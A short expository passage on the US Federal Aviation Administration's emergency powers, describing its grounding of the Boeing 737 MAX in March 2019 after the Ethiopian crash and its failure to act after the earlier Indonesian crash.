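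American aviation regulators have had better rules for emergency action. On 13 March 2019, three days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft using powers Congress had given it long before. It later published the changes it would require and took public comments on them, so airlines and Boeing could see what they had to do. The planes were allowed to fly again in November 2020. But these powers had not made the agency act quickly after another 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. It let the planes keep flying for four and a half months, until the second crash killed 157 more.
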